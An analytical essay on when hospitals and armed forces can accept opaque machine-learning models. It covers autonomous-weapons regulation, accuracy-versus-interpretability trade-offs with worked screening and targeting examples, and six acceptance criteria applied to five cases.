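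Hegseth has told the Pentagon to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons faster, generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. He signed the memo on 28 September and later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read good test results, but not to order new tests if those results leave a question open. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that the armed services also cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is easy to apply to a new fuse, but when developers retrain a network, nobody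 may know whether the change is material until they test it again. The danger to civilians is limited because the targets are drones, although Patriot was also built to shoot down uncrewed targets and has hit crewed aircraft by mistake.

### The Red Cross, its opponents and the talks in Geneva

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target human beings. It would restrict the rest by limiting, for example, the type of target and the area and duration of use. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate is likely to be indiscriminate. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) similarly notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

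The ICRC's wording concerns a weapon's effects, not its calculations, so it would not necessarily ban every black box. Suppose an army sends a drone with an opaque tank detector over an empty stretch of desert for one hour. Nobody can explain how the detector works, but the drone's users can predict fairly well what it might hit. They could not do so if the same drone searched a city for a day, and an interpretable detector would help only a little.

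Several military powers oppose new binding rules. The United States has long held that existing law covers these weapons, and argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. Existing law does largely cover them, since the Protocol forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. The claim about sparing civilians may be true, but outsiders cannot check it without public error rates. The ICRC's case for a new treaty is strongest on predictability, because existing law does not specify how well users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects. Each state decides that for itself, often in secret.

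States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements for an instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to give negotiators one year to turn those elements into a binding protocol.

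The conference, which ended early on 21 November, did not do so. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

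InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a protocol. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for talks outside it. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took that route in 1997 and 2008 and obtained strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither.

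## Criteria for accepting a black box, with worked examples

Few laws forbid black boxes, so hospitals and armed forces mostly have to decide for themselves when to rely on one. Rudin, London and Chan have each proposed conditions that could guide them.

Rudin considers banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. She concedes that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning might help. Her weaker proposal would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

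London would restrict each model to tasks where tests have shown it is accurate. He wants developers to find the conditions in which the model fails and to compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals would then keep auditing it.

Chan accepts a black box only for patients in desperate situations, who must consent under criteria like those for experimental treatments, and for outputs that the doctor can confirm herself. Inexperienced doctors are probably the most likely to defer to the machine, so he suggests they might wait before using one. A doctor who still disagrees with the output after asking a colleague may follow her own judgement, or explain the disagreement to the patient and let him choose.

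### A case on which they disagree

Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a black box that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers had, and detected them faster, though a smaller share of its alarms were correct. In a later randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. The dispatchers who received alerts seem to have disregarded many of them. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suggests poor training, lack of trust and the number of false alarms as possible reasons.

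Rudin's rule permits this tool as long as no interpretable model recognises cardiac arrests from speech equally well, and nobody seems to have published such a model. London would probably oppose using the tool, because it was accurate on recordings but did not help in the trial. Chan's first exception does not apply, because the patient, though certainly in dire straits, is unconscious and can't consent. Chan's second exception does apply, because the dispatcher can ask the caller whether the patient is breathing.

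Suppose instead that the trial had succeeded and someone then built an equally accurate points score from the caller's answers to a few questions. London could accept either tool, while Rudin would forbid the black box. Chan would allow the black box because the dispatcher can still check it.

Each position has a gap. A black box can satisfy Rudin's rule and still fail at a particular hospital. London's tests might never include a comparison with an interpretable model. Chan's exceptions would exclude software that estimates a healthy woman's five-year risk of breast cancer, however accurate, because a radiologist cannot confirm a cancer that has not developed yet.

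### How much risk a small gain can justify

In this invented example, a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. It can use a black box or a points score, and both wrongly flag the same number of healthy people. The black box normally finds more cancers, but it may have a hidden fault, such as reliance on a shortcut that does not work at this hospital. The conditions that expose the fault also make the points score perform slightly worse.

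| | Found by the black box | Found by the points score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden fault | 90 | 85 | +5 |
| Hidden fault | 60 | 80 | −20 |

If q is the probability of the fault, the black box's expected advantage is

(1 − q) × 5 + q × (−20) = 5 − 25q

This is positive only if q is below 20%. In general, the break-even probability is the gain without a fault divided by the sum of that gain and the loss with a fault. If the black box normally found only one more cancer than the score, q would have to be below 1/21, or about 5%. If it found ten more, q would only have to be below about 33%. A hospital therefore needs much stronger evidence against hidden faults when the black box is only slightly better than the score.

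The result depends on assuming that the fault harms the black box more. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with LightGBM, a black box of the same kind as XGBoost. The researchers removed one region of each data set from training and tested both models on it, as if a hospital had built a model without any patients in their sixties who had high blood pressure. The additive model's accuracy fell less on 18 of 22 data sets. The median difference was about 0.12 in R², the share of variation explained, but both models' accuracy often fell a great deal. The 22 data sets exclude 13 others on which neither model did better than guessing the average.

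None of the 22 data sets contained patients' records, and Dimitriadis and colleagues did not test shortcuts. A simple model can learn a shortcut too, as Epic's first sepsis model did with antibiotic orders. Many shifts are milder than the one in the example. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested large networks trained in advance on many tables of data. The networks generally performed worse when the data changed, but the AUC of the worst-affected group fell by only about 0.02 on average. After a drop that small, the black box in the example might still find more cancers than the score.

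### How validation and monitoring lower the risk

Before using the black box, a hospital can run it on its own past patients. Suppose the hospital puts q at 30%, which is too high, and has the records of ten patients who turned out to have cancer. It decides to go ahead only if the black box finds at least eight of them. A sound black box finds 90% of cancers and would pass 93% of the time. A faulty one finds 60% and would pass 17% of the time. If it passes, the probability of a fault becomes

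(0.30 × 0.17) / (0.30 × 0.17 + 0.70 × 0.93) ≈ 0.07

When q is 7%, the black box should find about three more cancers than the score. With 50 past cancers and a pass mark of 39, the hospital would reject a sound black box or accept a faulty one less than 1% of the time.

This test can detect only faults that affect the hospital's existing records. To learn how well software works on current patients and equipment, a hospital can run it silently, without using its results in care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in London. The researchers had used mammograms from 2016 to set the software's threshold for recalling women. In about the first two weeks of the 2023 test, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening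 service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. New thresholds cut the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new images, so the main problem was the threshold, which is easy to change.

Equipment changes can cause the same problem later. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI program would have recalled. Resetting the program's threshold cut its recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. But a new threshold is not always enough. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third, but the software alone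 still did worse than the existing system of two readers and a consensus conference.

These faults were easy to notice because they greatly changed the number of flags. The fault in the invented example is much harder to notice. At a specificity of 95%, the black box wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so it flags 585 people if it is sound and 555 if it is faulty. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Counting missed cancers is also a slow way to detect a fault. Kelly and colleagues had only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and the weekly results varied so much that a gradual decline would have been difficult to detect.

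A hospital could find such a fault sooner by running the points score alongside the black box and sending everyone flagged by either for further tests. A sound black box misses 10 of the 100 cancers, so the score can find at most 10 that the black box missed. If the black box is faulty, it finds 60 cancers while the score finds 80, so the score finds at least 20 that the black box missed. Real counts would vary randomly, but a hospital that kept them would have a good chance of noticing the fault within a year. Using both methods would mean more follow-up tests.

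Detecting the fault early lowers the share of patients it affects. Suppose that q is 30% and that the hospital would discover a fault after three months and switch to the score. Over a year, the black box's expected advantage is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 20, or two extra cancers found. Without monitoring, the hospital would expect to find 2.5 fewer cancers than with the score.

Many hospitals do not take these precautions. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of the American hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 58.1% monitored them after deployment. The remaining 42% have little basis for assuming that q stays low.

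### What rarity does to a targeting system

In the second example, also invented, a program looks for combatants in a region of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 of whom are combatants. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99%, both higher than the retinopathy system's in its trial.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combatants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

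Only 48% of the people it flags are combatants. An army that attacked everyone on the list would attack 9,900 civilians.

The screening software scores even lower on this measure. At 95% specificity, 90 of the 585 people it flags have cancer, or about 15%, which is close to what real programmes accept. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany and found that 17.9% of those recalled had cancer when radiologists used AI, and 14.9% when they did not. The radiologists chose when to use it, which may explain part of the difference. A low figure is tolerable at this stage because recalled women have further tests before any cancer treatment. Among women whose radiologists used AI, 64.5% of biopsies found cancer.

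The army could try to make the program more accurate instead of adding a check. For 95% of flagged people to be combatants, the program would need a specificity of 99.95%, and it would still wrongly flag about 470 civilians. To be confident that the program had reached that specificity, testers would have to run it on more than 6,000 people known to be civilians without a single false flag.

Human review helps only if it distinguishes combatants from civilians. If analysts gather separate evidence on each person, confirm 90% of the combatants and clear 95% of the civilians, the list then contains 8,100 combatants and 495 civilians, so about 6% of the people on it are civilians. If the analysts only reread the data the program used, which also counts as human review, and approve 90% of each group, 8,910 civilians remain and still make up 52% of the list.

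If a good check takes two hours, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need about 47 days to check 18,900 flagged people. If the commander wants the list in a week, the analysts would have about 18 minutes for each person.

### Six criteria

These conditions and calculations suggest six criteria for accepting a black box:

1. In tests, it beats the best interpretable rival by enough to outweigh the risk of a hidden fault.
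2. The people who run it learn whether its outputs were right.
3. Someone checks its output against other evidence before any irreversible act.
4. Conditions stay close to those in the tests, and no adversary is trying to defeat it.
5. Nobody owes the affected person reasons that only the model could supply.
6. The hospital or army can stop using it and still do the work.

These criteria apply to decisions that could seriously harm someone. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, accepts that low-stakes uses may not need interpretability.

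The first criterion could delay a useful tool indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a better interpretable model does not exist. Patients would miss the extra diagnoses while researchers kept looking. The search therefore needs a limit. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, a company would only have to report on the interpretable methods it tried. The company has a motive to try methods that perform badly. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this, but a hospital would be safer if someone independent built the interpretable model for comparison. An additive model with pairwise terms is a reasonable choice. The one that Dimitriadis and colleagues built ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 ordinary data sets.

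Colleagues can question a doctor about her reasons and inspect a points score, but for a black box, test results are nearly all the evidence there is. It is therefore fair to hold a black box to the second criterion, even though doctors often never learn whether their own judgements were right. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor can appraise a black box's development and testing as she would a treatment trial, and compare her patient with the people in the training data. This is a good defence, but it works only where somebody has recorded what happened to those people.

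A human check can also cancel the benefit of a more accurate machine. This may have happened in Copenhagen, where the software recognised cardiac arrests that dispatchers went on to miss. The third criterion does not require a check there, because chest compressions are not irreversible in the way that surgery or an air strike is. The emergency service could have let the software trigger the instructions to the caller automatically, provided that false alarms did not take too many ambulances away from other patients. Before an irreversible act, a check is usually worth some loss of accuracy, unless the delay would be deadly.

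An army can let its own engineers read a model without showing it to the enemy, so it doesn't need a black box to keep the enemy from exploiting the model. Some people prefer opaque models when there is an adversary, because he can't easily exploit a model that he can't read. Rudin replies that if people can game a model, it probably measured the wrong thing, since someone who improves her credit score should also become a better borrower. That reply fails in war, where an enemy who learns that a program looks for gun barrels will cover his guns and be just as dangerous.

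There is also slight evidence that interpretable models are harder to fool. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) tested models that estimate the emotion in a piece of music. When the researchers altered the recordings to mislead the models, an interpretable one lost less accuracy than two black boxes. Training the black boxes on altered recordings also made them distinctly more robust, so an army could try protecting a black box this way instead of replacing it. However, results on music may not hold for military uses such as recognizing tanks.

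Whether a black box meets the fifth criterion depends on when the patient needs an explanation. Chan would say that the criterion excludes almost all of medicine, because every patient deserves one. The NHS screening software that Kelly and colleagues worked with required a reason for every recall, and the AI did not supply one. A recalled woman can reasonably accept that the AI flagged her mammogram and that it needs another look. If the clinic then diagnoses cancer, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy. But a patient who loses her place on a transplant list has no later test that could explain why.

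Ramachandram and colleagues claim that most people would hesitate to trust an unexplained tool with a 2% error rate, even if the alternative were a doctor who explains everything and is wrong 15% of the time. They give no data for this, and the English jurors who voted on stroke diagnosis mostly chose accuracy over explanation. The criterion concerns only whether people have a right to an explanation, not whether they would prefer one.

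A hospital may have the authority to withdraw a system but be unable to work without it. Radiologists who have read mammograms only with software for five years may no longer read them well without it, and a hospital that has dismissed half of its radiologists cannot return to its old way of working. The sixth criterion therefore requires regular practice without the system. Screening already provides some of this practice, because the software that Kelly and colleagues tested cannot process every case and a human second reader has to read the rest. A hospital could also withdraw a good system too hastily after one terrible mistake. It can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what error rate would make it stop using the system.

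### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to five uses of a black box. The entries summarise the trials, hospital records and military evidence described earlier, and several are judgements that informed people could disagree about.

| | Retinal screening | Sepsis alert | Organ allocation | Missile defence | Target nomination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain over an interpretable rival | Untested, but much better than no examination | Beat an older simple model, but not in a fair comparison | Small for kidneys, perhaps larger for livers | Unpublished | Unpublished |
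| Known outcomes | Yes | Yes, with some distortion | Only for the choice made | Partly | Rarely |
| Independent check | Yes, before treatment | Yes, at the bedside | Limited | Usually no time | Possible |
| Stable, with no adversary | Yes, with the same camera | Varies between hospitals | Mostly | No | No |
| No duty to give reasons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for a missile | No |
| Can be withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at some risk | Yes |
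| Verdict | Accept | Accept after a silent local test | Use an interpretable model | Accept within narrow limits | Not as grounds for an attack |

Retinal screening does not strictly meet the first criterion, because the trial did not include an interpretable model for comparison. But many people with diabetes go without an eye examination, and for them the realistic alternative to the software is no screening. If someone built an equally accurate interpretable system, a clinic should switch to it. The main weakness is that patients who test negative get no second test. However, the disease usually develops slowly, so the clinic has another chance to find a missed case at the next screening.

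A sepsis alert leads first to an examination, and a doctor can stop antibiotics that turn out to be unnecessary. The hospital should run the black-box alert and an additive model silently on the same patients, counting only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. If the two perform about equally well, it should choose the additive model. The break-even calculation supports this choice even if the black box performs very slightly better.

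In organ allocation, a black box mainly fails the criteria on reasons and outcomes. *Application of artificial intelligence and machine learning in lung transplantation* suggests adding explanations such as SHAP to opaque models, and calls clinical validation the most critical requirement. SHAP can mislead when factors have a combined effect, so it would be a poor basis for an appeal by a patient who lost her place. Validation is also incomplete, because records of patients who died waiting do not show how long they would have lived with a new lung. A transplant service could still run a black box in the background to measure how much accuracy it loses by using an interpretable score.

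In missile defence, the crew may die while waiting for a person to check the system's output, so limits on when the system may be used have to replace that check. A warship under attack in open sea, far from any air route, could let an opaque system fire automatically for a few minutes. A battery beside a busy airfield should not, because a wrong classification can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, as one did in 2003. The limits have to depend on what other aircraft are nearby, which the commander can find out without understanding the classifier. The commander also needs a rehearsed procedure for returning the system to manual control.

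Target nomination is seldom so urgent, at least when the target is a building or a person whom analysts have followed for weeks. An army might use the program to decide whom its analysts examine first, as long as the case for attacking anyone rests on evidence the program did not use. The army should also count how many of the flagged people the analysts clear. In the invented example, 52% of the flagged people are civilians, so if the analysts cleared only one in ten of them all, most of the civilians would still be on the list.
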